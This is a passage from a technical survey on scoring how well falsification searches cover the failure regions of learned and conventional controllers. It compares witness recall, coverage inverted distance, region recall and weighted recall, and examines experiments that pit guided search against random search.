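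The neural network labelled both the grid and the search results, so the two refer to the same system. But the scores measure how well the search found the network's failures, not the simulator's. If the network's error rate on the grid matched its error rate on the test data, about 4,000 of the 100,000 labels would be wrong, which is more than enough to hide a small failure region completely.

### How the scaling of the inputs changes the result

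The inputs are measured in metres, seconds and kilometres per hour, so they must be scaled before a single distance r can cover them all. Nabhan and colleagues scaled each input to run from 0 to 1 over its permitted range. If only one input differs between two runs, r = 0.15 corresponds to 7.5 kilometres per hour in the other car's speed or 29 metres in the initial distance. At 60 kilometres per hour, 29 metres is nearly the entire two-second gap, so two runs that a driver would consider very different can count as the same discovery.

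The score also depends on the range chosen for each input. The initial distance could be up to 200 metres. If the team had stopped at 100 metres, r = 0.15 would have corresponded to about 14 metres, and less of the unsafe set would have counted as found, even with the same car, search and failures. A tester who knows the system can avoid this by dividing each input by its own fixed tolerance, such as the smallest change in speed that noticeably alters the run.

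Linear rescaling does not change the ratio of two volumes, because stretching an axis multiplies both volumes by the same factor. The ratio does change if testers switch from speed to the logarithm of speed, which gives low speeds more weight.

### Coverage Inverted Distance

Sorokin and colleagues avoid choosing an r by averaging distances instead of comparing them with a threshold. For each failing reference point, they take the distance to the nearest found failure. The Coverage Inverted Distance (CID) is the mean of these distances:

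CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) × Σ (distance from z to the nearest point of A), summed over all z in Z

A lower CID is better, and zero means the search found every reference point. The published definition allows other averages, but the paper's experiments use this one. If witness recall is plotted against r, the area between the curve and the 100 per cent line equals CID, because the mean of a set of distances equals the share of them greater than r, added up over all r. CID therefore summarises witness recall at all radii in one number.

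An illustration of CID uses two separate failure regions in a unit square, with reference points 0.1 apart. A handful of found failures in each region gives a CID of 0.163, and failures spread well through both regions give 0.084. Many failures in one region and none in the other give a worse score, 0.237, so in this example CID penalizes a search that misses a region entirely.

The penalty for missing a region depends on that region's share of the reference points. In the invented system, the strip has one thirty-first of the area. The disc search has distances near zero in the disc and about 0.4 in the strip, which gives a CID of 0.4/31 = 0.013. The six-point search has an average distance of 0.065 in the disc and 0.125 in the strip, which gives a CID of 0.067. The disc search therefore scores far better, even though it missed the strip entirely and the six-point search hit both regions.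 A search could score well by concentrating on large regions and ignoring small ones.

Extra failures never make CID worse, so leaving out near-copies does not improve a search's score. For the same reason, A must contain only real failures. If it included safe test inputs, a search could lower its CID just by covering the whole input space. CID is undefined for a run that finds no failure, since there is no nearest one, and leaving such runs out of the average would favour methods that often find nothing.

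The CID value also depends on the reference set. Sorokin and colleagues call a reference set optimal if it has at least one point in every failure region. They show that, for such sets, CID's error shrinks in proportion to the distance between neighbouring reference points, but they could not verify that their own sets were optimal.

Their results for the parking system show how large the effect can be. Under the loosest definition of failure, 3.6 per cent of the grid points failed. One search method's mean CID was 0.076, 0.071 and 0.073 on grids of 1,000, 8,000 and 15,625 points. Under the strictest definition, only 0.4 per cent failed, so the smallest grid would contain about four failures, and the same method's mean CID was 0.382, 0.259 and 0.272. Under the middle definition, two of the other methods changed places. One led on the smallest grid, 0.445 to 0.489 (lower is better), and trailed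 on the next, 0.352 to 0.340. The scores varied too much between runs for either lead to mean much, but the reversal shows that a coarse reference set can change which method scores better in a close comparison.

### Filling in the space between failures

Witness recall and CID count only the surroundings of each found failure as discovered. Another option is to count everything between the failures as well. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) does this for ordinary numerical programs, not controllers. The method starts from one failing input and moves outward in a straight line until a test passes. It then steps back and forth, halving the step, until it is close to the edge of the failure region. After repeating this in many directions, it draws the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the failures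 found. The score is the area of the hull divided by the true area of the region, or the corresponding volumes in higher dimensions.

Under this rule, a few failures near the edge can be enough to discover most of a compact region, but narrow regions are much harder. In simulations with regions 100 times as long as they were wide, and with 1,000 failures found near the edge, a version of the method that moved only in fixed directions scored from 1.0 to below 0.1. It scored high when one of its directions ran along the region and low otherwise. The strip in the invented system is 250 times as long as it is wide.

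The hull can also include safe inputs. Huang and colleagues point out that the ratio can exceed 1 if the region has a dent. A single hull around both the disc and the strip would be worse, since it would contain mostly safe inputs. When U is known, testers can correct this by drawing a separate hull for each region and counting only the part inside U.

### Region recall

Volume gives the strip almost no weight. Region recall instead counts every failure region equally:

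region recall = (number of failure regions with at least one found failure) / (number of failure regions)

On region recall, the disc search scores 1/2 and the six-point search 2/2, which reverses their ranking by volume at r = 0.02. A single failure is enough to discover a region of any size, so a search can reach full region recall while finding almost nothing of each region. A hundred tiny regions also count a hundred times as much as one region that makes up most of U.

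An experiment with a learned controller shows the same disagreement between volume and regions. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a controller that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. They simulated all 1,152 combinations of six settings, including the weather, the waiting time before the manoeuvre, and the speed and heading at which the controller switches phases. The controller failed in 957 cases, so the set of interest was the 195 successes. They then replayed a search on the stored results to see how many of these successes it would have found with fewer trials.

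A recall figure means little unless the report states which set it refers to. The search used 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 successes, or 93 per cent. But successes occurred at six of the twelve combinations of switching speed and heading, and the search found them at only four of those six, or 67 per cent. At the other two combinations, 12.5 and 2.1 per cent of all points succeeded, but the 68 points that the search tried there all failed. For the failures, the same run would score 450 out of 957, or 47 per cent, if only the tested points count.

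Region recall also requires a definition of "connected". Chandra Shekar and colleagues treat two grid points as neighbours if they differ by one level in one setting. In its last stage, their search tests all neighbours of every success it has found, so the 14 successes it missed cannot be connected to any that it found. If diagonal steps also counted, some might belong to a larger region.

The strip shows how much the rule for linking failures into regions can change the score. If the strip lies at an irregular angle on the grid with a spacing of 0.01, the ten or so grid points inside it are typically several grid steps apart, so the one-step rule would count them as ten separate regions. With the disc, the invented system would have eleven regions, and the six-point search would score at most 2/11 instead of 2/2. Linking points over a longer distance would join the ten into one strip. But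 if that distance exceeded the gap between the strip and the disc, everything would become one region, and the disc search would score 1/1 without finding a failure in the strip. A finer grid removes most of the ambiguity. Where that takes too much computation, testers can simulate a few points between two neighbouring failures to see whether they belong to the same region.

Clusters of similar known failures are a common substitute for failure regions. Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini (2026), in *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026*, used them to score competing tools that test a chatbot for car manuals, which is not a controller. They pooled the failures of all the tools, clustered them with k-means, and scored each tool by the share of clusters it hit. They took the idea from *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), which applies it to learned agents. The tool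 with the most failures, 898, had the lowest average share, about 67 per cent over the eight test set-ups. A simple random baseline averaged about 85 per cent, slightly more than the best competing tool.

These results confirm that counting failures can be misleading, but the clusters are not failure regions. K-means assigns each failure to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, so it can split a long strip into several clusters or combine two small regions that lie close together. Like any pooled reference set, the clusters also leave out any failures that every tool missed.

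### Recall weighted by likelihood

All the scores so far treat every input as equally important, or every region. In operation, some inputs occur far more often than others. If p(x) is the probability density of test input x in operation, then

weighted recall = (probability of the found part of U) / (probability of U)

The denominator is the failure probability, which Corso and colleagues define as the expected share of failures when test inputs follow the distribution p. On a grid, testers only have to add up the probabilities of the failing points.

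Suppose that in practice the invented system starts in the disc in one of every 1,000 runs and in the strip in four, because operators often start it almost exactly on the line where the controller switches sides. The failure probability is then 0.005. The disc search found only the disc, which contributes 0.001 of that probability, so its weighted recall is 20 per cent, although its volume recall is 97 per cent.

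Scoring the six-point search still requires choosing a radius. If starts are evenly distributed within each region, r = 0.02 covers about 4 per cent of the disc's probability and 8 per cent of the strip's, for a weighted recall of 7 per cent. With r = 0.1, the search covers the whole disc and 40 per cent of the strip, for a weighted recall of 52 per cent.

Weighted recall measures how much of the unsafe set's total probability a search finds, whereas adaptive stress testing is used to find the single most likely failure. That failure may lie in a narrow region with little total probability, so a search can find it and still have low weighted recall.

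The score's accuracy depends on the model p. If testers assign almost no probability to unusual conditions, the failures that occur there contribute almost nothing to either the numerator or the denominator. Weighting by probability also doesn't account for how severe a failure is, unless testers multiply each input's probability by the expected harm. However, once p is fixed, a given set of inputs has the same probability in any units, even if testers replace speed with its logarithm, so scaling affects the score only through r.

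For systems too large for a grid, Corso and colleagues describe importance sampling as a way to estimate the failure probability. Testers draw inputs from a distribution q that makes failures more common than p does, and weight each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the difference. They could use the same weights to estimate weighted recall, by dividing the total weight of the sampled failures within r of a found failure by the total weight of all sampled failures. This works only if q can produce every kind of failure that p can. If testers build q from the falsifier's own results, q may almost never sample the regions the falsifier missed, and the estimate will then be too high.

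### Dispersion and discrepancy

Two measures of input coverage, dispersion and discrepancy, resemble recall in form. Corso and colleagues describe both as ways to decide when to stop testing.

Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that fits into the input space without containing a tested point. Equivalently, it is the greatest distance from any possible input to the nearest test:

dispersion = max over all inputs x of (distance from x to the nearest tested point)

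It is hard to compute in many dimensions, and one large gap determines the result. A milder version averages the distance from each point of a grid to the nearest test, counting no distance as larger than the grid spacing δ:

coverage = 1 − (1/δ) × (mean over grid points of min(distance to the nearest test, δ))

Apart from this cap, average dispersion differs from CID only in the points it uses. CID averages the distance from each failing grid point to the nearest found failure, while average dispersion averages the distance from every grid point to the nearest test, whatever its outcome.

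Discrepancy compares the share of tests in a part B of the input space with that part's share of the volume:

D(B) = (share of tests in B) − (volume of B) / (volume of the whole space)

For any box in the test space, D is the difference between the share of tests that fall in the box and the share of the space it takes up. If half of all tests fall in a box that makes up 4 per cent of the space, D is 0.46. Star discrepancy is the largest value of D, which in practice is taken over a set of boxes. It is close to 0 if the tests are evenly spread and close to 1 if they all fall on the same spot.

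On the invented system, 100 tests at the centres of a 10 × 10 grid have a dispersion of only 0.07. About three of them land in the disc, and if the strip runs parallel to one side of the square, the tests have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the strip. The dispersion would be the same if the controller had no failures. If the disc search had run all its simulations inside the disc, its volume recall would be 97 per cent, but its star discrepancy would be about 0.96, almost the worst possible value.

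An evenness measure can easily reach its maximum, as it did in the stunt-driving experiment. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also computed the share of levels tested in each of the six settings. It was 100 per cent because the search had tried every level of every setting, such as each weather condition and waiting time, at least once. But the search missed the successes at two combinations of switching speed and heading.

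### Which score to use

The two imaginary searches receive these scores:

| Score | Disc search | Six-point search |
|---|---|---|
| Witness recall, r = 0.02 | 97% | 4% |
| Witness recall, r = 0.1 | 97% | 98% |
| CID (lower is better) | 0.013 | 0.067 |
| Region recall | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| Weighted recall, r = 0.02 | 20% | 7% |
| Weighted recall, r = 0.1 | 20% | 52% |

Region recall is the natural choice for repairing a controller, because an engineer needs at least one example of each separate problem, and the 400th failure in the disc adds little. Once a region is known, its extent also matters. Sorokin and colleagues note that engineers can use decision trees to infer the conditions that cause a set of failures. A tree built from failures in one corner of a region would give conditions that are too narrow. Witness recall computed separately for each region shows whether the examples are spread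 widely enough.

Estimating risk requires both weighted recall and the failure probability. At a weighted recall of 90 per cent, undiscovered failures occur once in 10,000 runs if the controller fails once in 1,000 runs, but once in 100 if it fails once in ten. A score without a model of operation can't distinguish these cases.

A plot of witness recall against r is more informative for comparing search methods than a single value, because it shows whether the ranking depends on the radius. CID is a reasonable summary of the plot if all methods use the same reference set. Neither the plot nor CID gives much weight to small regions, so a comparison should also report region recall. When the test inputs are disturbance sequences, experimenters can compute the same nearest-neighbour distances between failing trajectories. Whichever score they use, they should fix the radius, the scaling and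 the definition of connectedness before they see any results, because changing r alone can reverse which method scores higher on the invented system.

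## Comparing a falsifier with random search

A falsifier's recall means little without a baseline, because even unguided sampling finds part of the true unsafe set U. The usual baseline is random search, which draws every test input uniformly from the permitted bounds and ignores the results of earlier simulations. If random search reaches the same recall with the same number of simulations, the falsifier's guidance has not improved recall.

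### Setting up a fair comparison

Both methods have to search within the bounds used to compute U and use the same failure condition. When a system has several requirements, merging them into one failure condition can hide differences between the methods. *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (2025) compares simulated annealing with uniform random search. On one model, both methods found a failure in all ten runs, but the failures violated different requirements. Separate recall figures for each requirement would show this difference.

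Both methods must also run the same number of simulations, counting those that train the falsifier's model or start its search. Running time is a poor substitute for this count. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a generative model to produce sensor errors that make a simulated car crash at an intersection. Training took 16 to 90 hours, depending on which direction the other car came from, while the competing method took about 32 hours each time. Some of the difference in their results may come from the extra time.

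The score should include every failure found during the run, even those the search later discards. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) instead scores 1,000 fresh samples from generators trained on up to 100,000 simulations. That is the right measure for a tool that will keep generating failures, but it omits any failures found during training.

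Since both methods involve chance, the experimenter repeats each one, typically ten times, and plots the average recall against the budget, because the ranking can change as the budget grows. In the parking experiment by Sorokin and colleagues, random search overtook a diversified search under the strictest failure definition only after 1,500 of 2,000 simulations, so stopping at 1,000 would have reversed the ranking.

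A significance test then shows whether chance alone could easily explain the difference. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test sorts the runs of both methods by score and calculates how often equally good methods would produce an ordering at least as lopsided. The Vargha–Delaney effect size measures how large the difference is. It compares every run of one method with every run of the other and gives the share of pairs in which the first method scores higher, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and 0 or 1 means that the two sets of scores do not overlap. Ten runs of each method give 100 pairs, but these come from only twenty runs, so a large effect can fail to reach significance.

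### Getting a set of failures from a search that stops at one

Many falsifiers stop at their first failure, so they have almost no recall. An experimenter can make them return a set of failures, but each way of doing so changes what the comparison measures.

The simplest way to look for several failure regions is to restart the search from a new random point after each failure. The chance of finding a region then depends more on how many starting points lead the search there than on the region's size. In the invented system, with its disc of area 0.030 and strip of area 0.001, 500 random simulations hit the strip at least once with probability 0.39. If a falsifier needs ten simulations per restart, the same budget allows 50 restarts. To match random search, at least 1 per cent of all starting points must lead it to the strip, which is ten times the strip's area. If the robustness score slopes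 towards the disc almost everywhere, most restarts will end in the disc again.

*SHIFT* (2026) reports a similar problem in testing ordinary software, where the goal is to execute as many branches of the code as possible. Hill climbing with random restarts repeatedly sampled similar regions and covered 3,519 of 3,800 branches. A version that carried information about explored regions from one restart to the next covered 3,569, a small gain of 1.3 percentage points.

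Another way is to continue the search after a failure and store each failing input in an archive. This leaves the search unchanged, so the score measures how much of U the search happens to cross on its way to the worst failure. Some archives accept a new failure only if it is far enough from all stored ones. This keeps the list readable but can discard witnesses, so the experimenter should score the full log of failures instead of the thinned archive.

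Archives can also guide the search. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) tests learned robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. Its archive divides the policy's internal representations into cells and scores each cell by the highest failure rate found there. A near-copy of a known failure therefore adds nothing to the total score, while a failure in an empty cell adds a lot. The total measures how many internally different situations cause failures. It can differ from the share of U found in the space of test inputs, because a large failure region may occupy only a few cells and a small one may occupy many.

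Penalising a search for closeness to known failures, or equivalently rewarding distance from them, changes its objective directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) does this for AST. It divides each vehicle's path into a fixed number of segments and uses the segments' centres to calculate how much two paths differ. The reward includes a term for how much a failure differs from the best failures found so far, multiplied by a factor that the user chooses. The search still favours the most likely failure when this factor is small, but may favour an improbable failure because it is new when the factor is large. A recall figure for such a search therefore applies only to the factor used, not to AST in general.

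### What random search would find

The expected witness recall of random search follows from U by a short calculation. Take a failing reference point z and a radius r, and let v be the share of the whole input space that both fails and lies within r of z. One uniform draw becomes a witness for z with probability v and misses with probability 1 − v. Since the draws are independent, all N of them miss with probability (1 − v)^N, and so

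probability that z has a witness = 1 − (1 − v)^N

The average of this probability over all reference points is the expected witness recall.

In the invented system, let N be 500 and r be 0.05. A circle of that radius has an area of 0.00785. For a point in the disc at least 0.05 from its edge, the whole circle fails, so v = 0.00785 and the probability of a witness is about 0.98. For a point in the strip away from its ends, the failing part of the circle is 0.1 long and 0.002 wide, so v = 0.0002 and the probability is 0.095. The probability is lower in the strip because almost all of the circle there is safe, and only a failing run counts as a witness.

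Random search is somewhat less likely to find points near the edge of the disc than points in the middle. On the edge, a little under half of the circle around a point fails, and the probability falls to 0.83. The average is about 0.94 over the whole disc and about 0.91 over all of U, so a falsifier that scores 90 per cent here does no better than random search. A falsifier that finds everything random search finds and also covers the entire strip gains only about three percentage points, so an experimenter who cares about narrow regions should report the strip separately.

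The formula also gives the number of simulations needed to find a witness with a chosen probability. For a probability of 95 per cent, this is about 380 simulations in the middle of the disc and about 15,000 in the strip.

An experimenter who has already computed the unsafe set U on a grid can estimate v for each failing point by counting the failing grid points within distance r of it and multiplying by the fraction of the space that each grid point represents. The random baseline then needs no further simulations, but it omits any unsafe region that the grid missed.

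Region recall has a similar formula. If region j fills a share p_j of the input space and there are M regions, then

expected region recall = (1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_j)^N]

With 500 simulations, random search almost certainly hits the disc and has a 39 per cent chance of hitting the strip, so its expected region recall is 0.70. Finding every region by random search is a version of the coupon collector problem, which concerns how many packets a buyer must open to collect every kind of coupon. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) uses the form with unequal probabilities and "null" draws, which yield no coupon and correspond to safe simulations. Most of the waiting time is spent on the rarest coupon, here the strip. Random search needs about 33 simulations on average to hit the disc, but about 1,001 to hit both regions.

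*The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (2012) fitted the same model to random tests of object-oriented programs. The results were consistent with fault probabilities that decrease exponentially from one fault to the next. If the probabilities of a controller's failure regions decrease in the same way, random search will find the first few regions quickly, then need several times as many simulations for each new region as for the one before.

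### The parking and digit experiment

Sorokin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far of guided and random search against a separately computed reference set, but neither of the two systems they tested is purely a learned controller. One is an automated valet parking system that combines a lidar-based object detector with a path planner and a path follower. The other is a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. It is learned but does not control anything, and each test is a single image.

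In the parking scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle and crosses the car's path. The car's speed ranges from 0.3 to 3 metres per second, and the pedestrian starts walking up to five seconds into the run. Two scores guide the search: how close the car comes to the pedestrian, with more weight on a pedestrian in front of the car, and how fast the car is moving at that moment. Three failure definitions set increasingly strict thresholds on these scores. The finest grid has 15,625 points, with 25 values for each of the three parameters. Of these points, 558 failed under the loosest definition, 90 under the middle one and 62 under the strictest. The paper gives the time for these simulations as about 43 hours in one place and 86.8 hours in another, or about 10 or 20 seconds each.

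For the digits, the team took 20 images of a handwritten 5 that the network classified correctly, then slightly distorted the strokes. The search favoured dim images for which the network assigned high confidence to a wrong digit. Under the three failure definitions, which required successively higher confidence in the wrong digit, between 18 and 27 per cent of the 1,000 reference inputs failed.

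The experiment compared random search with three guided methods:

- NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of test inputs, 40 in the parking experiment, and produces new ones by combining and slightly changing the best.
- The diversified version of NSGA-II adds a third score for distance from earlier finds, and in each generation it replaces the worst inputs with random ones.
- OMOPSO is a particle swarm method, in which the test inputs move through the input space towards the best ones found so far.

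Each method ran ten times, with 2,000 simulations per run for the parking system and 1,000 evaluations for the digits. The team chose the settings for OMOPSO and the diversified search in preliminary experiments, partly by how well they covered the failures. Random search has no such settings, so any advantage from tuning went to the other two methods.

The score was Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), the average distance from a reference failure to the nearest failure found. These are the means for the parking system on the finest grid, where lower is better:

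| Method | Loosest definition | Middle definition | Strictest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 |
| Diversified NSGA-II | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 |
| OMOPSO | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 |

Random search had the best mean under every definition, although NSGA-II found far more failures. In one run under the loosest definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89. Under the strictest, the counts were 111 and 10. In plots of these runs, NSGA-II's failures are close together, while random search's are spread across the reference set.

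Random search draws its inputs uniformly, so its failures are a uniform sample of U, and the reference set is a nearly uniform sample of U as well. A guided search can beat random search on CID only if it spreads its failures more evenly than chance does, or finds so many more that their clustering no longer matters. Here the guided search found nearly five times as many failures as random search, which was not enough to make up for the clustering.

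Under the loosest definition, all ten runs of random search scored better than all ten runs of each guided method. Under the strictest, the published p-value for random search against NSGA-II is 0.084, and Sorokin and colleagues conclude that neither method covers the failures better than the other. That conclusion is too strong, because the effect size of 0.23 means that random search had the better score in 77 of the 100 pairs of runs, and ten runs are too few to establish that two methods are equally good.

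The p-value is also doubtful. The paper reports using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, but its figures look like those of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs each run of one method with a run of the other. With ten pairs, the smallest possible p-value from the signed-rank test is 2/1,024, or 0.00195, and the paper reports 0.0019 wherever the runs do not overlap. Under the strictest definition, it also reports 0.084 for NSGA-II and 0.049 for OMOPSO, although both have an effect size of 0.23. The rank-sum test would give the same p-value for both, about 0.04 without ties. It is the better choice because independent runs of two methods have no natural pairing. A p-value of 0.04 is still weak evidence with this many comparisons, but the difference is in the same direction as in the other results.

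On the digits, random search beat all three guided methods under every definition, with effect sizes between 0.02 and 0.08. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of all inputs fail, so 1,000 random draws find about 200 failures or more, which leaves a guided search little room to improve.

### Does the Pareto front explain the result?

All three guided methods use Pareto optimization, which handles several scores without merging them into one. A test input dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The inputs that no other input dominates form the Pareto set, and their scores form the Pareto front.

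Sorokin and colleagues attribute the poor coverage to the shape of this front. With two scores, the failures fill an area in the plane of scores, because the failure condition sets a threshold on each score. The Pareto front is a curve along the edge of that area. They argue that the same holds in the input space, where the parking failures fill a volume but the Pareto set is at most a surface. A search that converges to the Pareto set would then be unable to cover the failure region, whichever algorithm it used, because the set has too few dimensions.

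The geometry is plausible, but how much it matters depends on the radius. Suppose the Pareto set in the invented system were a quarter of the disc's edge, and a search found every point on it. Witness recall within the disc would be about 31 per cent at r = 0.05 and about 11 per cent at r = 0.02, approaching zero only as r does. A thin set of failures can therefore still score fairly well when the radius is large, so the dimensions alone do not determine a search's score.

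A larger problem is that the argument concerns the set to which the search finally converges, whereas the experiment scored the failures from all generations, many of which lie off the Pareto front. Also, the 429 failures and the 89 failures are both finite sets of points with no volume, so they differ in how far apart their points lie rather than in their number of dimensions.

The difference between the guided methods doesn't fit the explanation well either. Under the loosest definition, every run of OMOPSO covered the failures better than every run of NSGA-II, although OMOPSO found only 57 failures in the plotted run. The Pareto front can't account for this difference, because both methods optimized the same two scores and so had the same front.

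Searches that don't use a Pareto front can also cluster. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a version of their method that chose driving scenarios by a single score, predicted risk, and it repeatedly sampled the same failures.

A simpler explanation is that NSGA-II breeds new test inputs from its best existing ones, so once it has found some failures, most of its new inputs land near them. The diversified version counteracts this. In the plotted run under the loosest definition, it found 137 failures instead of 429, but its mean CID was about halfway between those of NSGA-II and random search. It closed an average of about 60 per cent of the gap over the three parking definitions, and about 44 per cent for the digits. This improvement doesn't show which explanation is right, because the third score also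 adds a dimension to the Pareto front.

A direct test would evaluate the final generation separately from the full log and add a genetic algorithm that uses only one score. If that algorithm clustered just as badly over the full log, the Pareto front could not be the main cause of the clustering.

### How quickly each method finds a first failure

Sorokin and colleagues also recorded the average iteration in which each method found its first parking failure. Under the three definitions, from loosest to strictest, this was 1.5, 4.5 and 3.4 for NSGA-II and 5, 7 and 10 for random search. They conclude that Pareto-based search is good at finding individual failures quickly, even though it covers the full set of failures poorly.

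The figures for random search are hard to reconcile with the grid results, at least if one iteration means 40 simulations for every method. Under the loosest definition, 3.6 per cent of inputs fail, so 40 random draws include at least one failure about 77 per cent of the time. Random search should then find its first failure in iteration 1.3 on average, rather than the reported 5. The same calculation gives 4.8 for the middle definition and 6.8 for the strictest. Against these values, NSGA-II is clearly faster only under the strictest definition, where it needed half as many iterations. OMOPSO, which needed 7.4 and 7.9 iterations under the two stricter definitions, is no faster.

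When failures are common, random search finds one almost at once, so guiding the search by near misses helps little. The rarer failures are, the more this guidance helps. The levitating magnet in the yearly falsification contest is an extreme case, since random sampling never made it fail.

An engineer who only wants to know whether a controller can fail should use a guided search when failures are rare. Random search is hard to improve on for mapping failures that make up a few per cent of the space. A tester can also divide the budget between the two.

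### Later comparisons

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this experiment on a learned controller with a separately computed unsafe set. The closest follow-up, by part of the same team, concerns applications built on language models. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot safety, in-car navigation and voice control of car functions in 18 configurations. They ran each method for two hours and repeated the runs six times. They then grouped the failures into clusters and measured the share of clusters each method reached.

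Plain guided search found the most failures overall but reached only 72 per cent of the clusters on average, compared with 78 per cent for random search. The better of two diversified searches also reached 78 per cent, and it found more failures than random search in most configurations. The difference in coverage between plain guided search and random search was largest in the safety tests of one open-weight model, where plain guided search reached 25 per cent of the clusters and random search 54 per cent. The trade-off between the number of failures found and their spread appeared again in a very different kind of system. As with any pooled reference set, the clusters leave out failures that all methods missed.

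In automated driving, *Dynasto* (2026) compares a genetic algorithm with random search for choosing a scenario's starting conditions. The genetic algorithm found slightly more clusters of failures, but the difference was not significant. A genetic algorithm also narrowly outperformed random search in the eye-surgery tests of Jiang and colleagues, but it had a head start.

For learned controllers, the evidence most favourable to guided search comes from *FATE-VLA* (2026), which tests four vision-language-action models with ten runs per method. Its baselines are random search and a method designed to spread its tests out. Searches guided by a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had higher failure rates than both baselines on three of the models. Their failing runs also covered a wider range of robot movements on most of the four. A search guided by a single decision tree sometimes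 covered less than the second baseline because it kept returning to one cluster of failures. Guided search can therefore find more failures, and more varied ones, than random search, but the result depends on the model that guides it.

### Searches built to cover failure regions

Parashar and colleagues designed their search to find failures that are both severe and varied. It selects scenarios unlike those already tested, keeps those with high predicted risk, then picks a spread-out batch from these. The predictions combine a few resource-intensive tests with many runs of a less demanding stand-in, such as a simulator in place of a real robot. Two of their test systems were learned controllers, one for a four-legged robot and one for a robot arm.

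The ablation study used a vision system that detects vehicles rather than a controller. The full method had a failure rate of 0.24 and a spread of 0.78. Without the two steps that promote variety, the failure rate rose to 0.32 but the spread fell to 0.48. Selecting only for novelty gave the widest spread, 0.91, and the lowest failure rate, 0.11. Spread can't replace recall, because it is based on the average distance between pairs of failures. Two tight clusters at opposite ends of the input space would score well even if the true unsafe set U filled everything in between.

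Other methods try to learn where the failure regions lie. Sorokin (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, trains a classifier to identify promising regions and uses it to steer NSGA-II. On a valet parking system, the method found more critical test cases than random search. Given the parking experiment above, a higher count does not show that it covered the failures better.

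*Part-X* (2021) maps the input space by dividing it into parts and classifying each as violating the requirement, satisfying it or undecided. A separate statistical model for each part predicts robustness between the simulated points, and the method bounds the probable error in the estimated volume of failures. The map is more convenient for a recall study than a list of failures because an experimenter can compare it with U directly, without choosing a radius. The experimenter must count predicted failures separately from those confirmed by simulation, because a model can predict failures that do not exist.

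Generative models come closest to sampling the whole of U. Wang and colleagues collected more than 1,000 random failures for each of four directions of approach, which took up to 707 million simulations for a single direction. The car followed a fixed policy, not a learned one. The coverage score is the share of these known failures with a generated sample nearby. For a car coming from the north, the diffusion model covered 90 per cent of the failures and the cross-entropy method, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to promising samples, covered 48 per cent. Here, too, the method with lower coverage had the higher failure rate, at 1.3 per cent compared with 0.5 per cent for the diffusion model.

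Delecki and colleagues used the same kind of score on a conventional system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. Each test input was a sequence of 1,200 sensor errors, drawn from a model of how likely each error is. About one sequence in 9,000 caused a crash. After 100,000 training simulations, samples from their diffusion model covered 98 per cent of the known failures, compared with 34 per cent for a cross-entropy method.

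The paper does not report a random baseline at that budget, but the formula for random search can be used to estimate one. The formula also works when some simulations are likelier than others, if v is a probability instead of a share of the space. About 11 of 100,000 random simulations would crash. The score counts a known failure as covered if a sample is at least as close to it as its fifth-nearest neighbour among 1,000 known failures. That neighbourhood holds about 0.5 per cent of the total failure probability, so 11 random failures would cover only about 5 per cent of the known failures. The diffusion model's 1,000 extra samples are far too few to explain its advantage. On a simulated lunar lander that fails about once in 1.8 million runs, a random search with the same budget would find 0.06 failures on average, so most such searches would have a recall of zero.

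## Narrow failure regions that sampling misses

Where a controller responds smoothly to its inputs, nearby starting states lead to similar runs, so failures tend to form broad regions. Thin or isolated failure regions usually arise where a small change in the state causes a large change in the action.

### How thin regions arise

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, can issue only five advisories. Its active network scores each advisory and the system issues the one with the lowest score, so the advisory changes abruptly where the two lowest scores cross. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues describe an example in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. When an intruder approached from directly behind, the system ordered either a strong left turn or a weak right turn, depending on the exact sideways position of the aircraft.

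Either turn may be safe if the system keeps to it. But an aircraft that starts very close to the line may turn left, drift across the line and then turn right, wasting the time it had to get out of the way. The designers tried to prevent such reversals by using the previous advisory to select which network runs next. This favours consistency, but it also means that if one advisory changes, a different network runs a second later, so two nearly identical encounters can develop quite differently.

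Over a long encounter, these switches can divide the starting states into more and more cells, each made up of all the states that receive the same sequence of advisories. Each further second can split a cell along another line. If a collision requires one particular sequence, it may be possible only from a thin region of starting states. But the splitting slows down, because small cells are less likely to straddle another line, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues observed with one of their two analysis tools.

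A controller with continuous outputs can also have thin failure regions. Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle, and its first steering action decides the outcome. The network steers fully left (+1) from starting positions on one side of a line and fully right (−1) from those on the other. Because its output is continuous, it must pass through zero in between, where the car drives straight at the obstacle. If the output changes linearly over a width of 0.01, and the car needs a steering action of at least 0.2 in either direction to get past, it crashes from a strip 0.002 wide. A network that switches more sharply crashes from a thinner strip, which sampling is less likely to hit.

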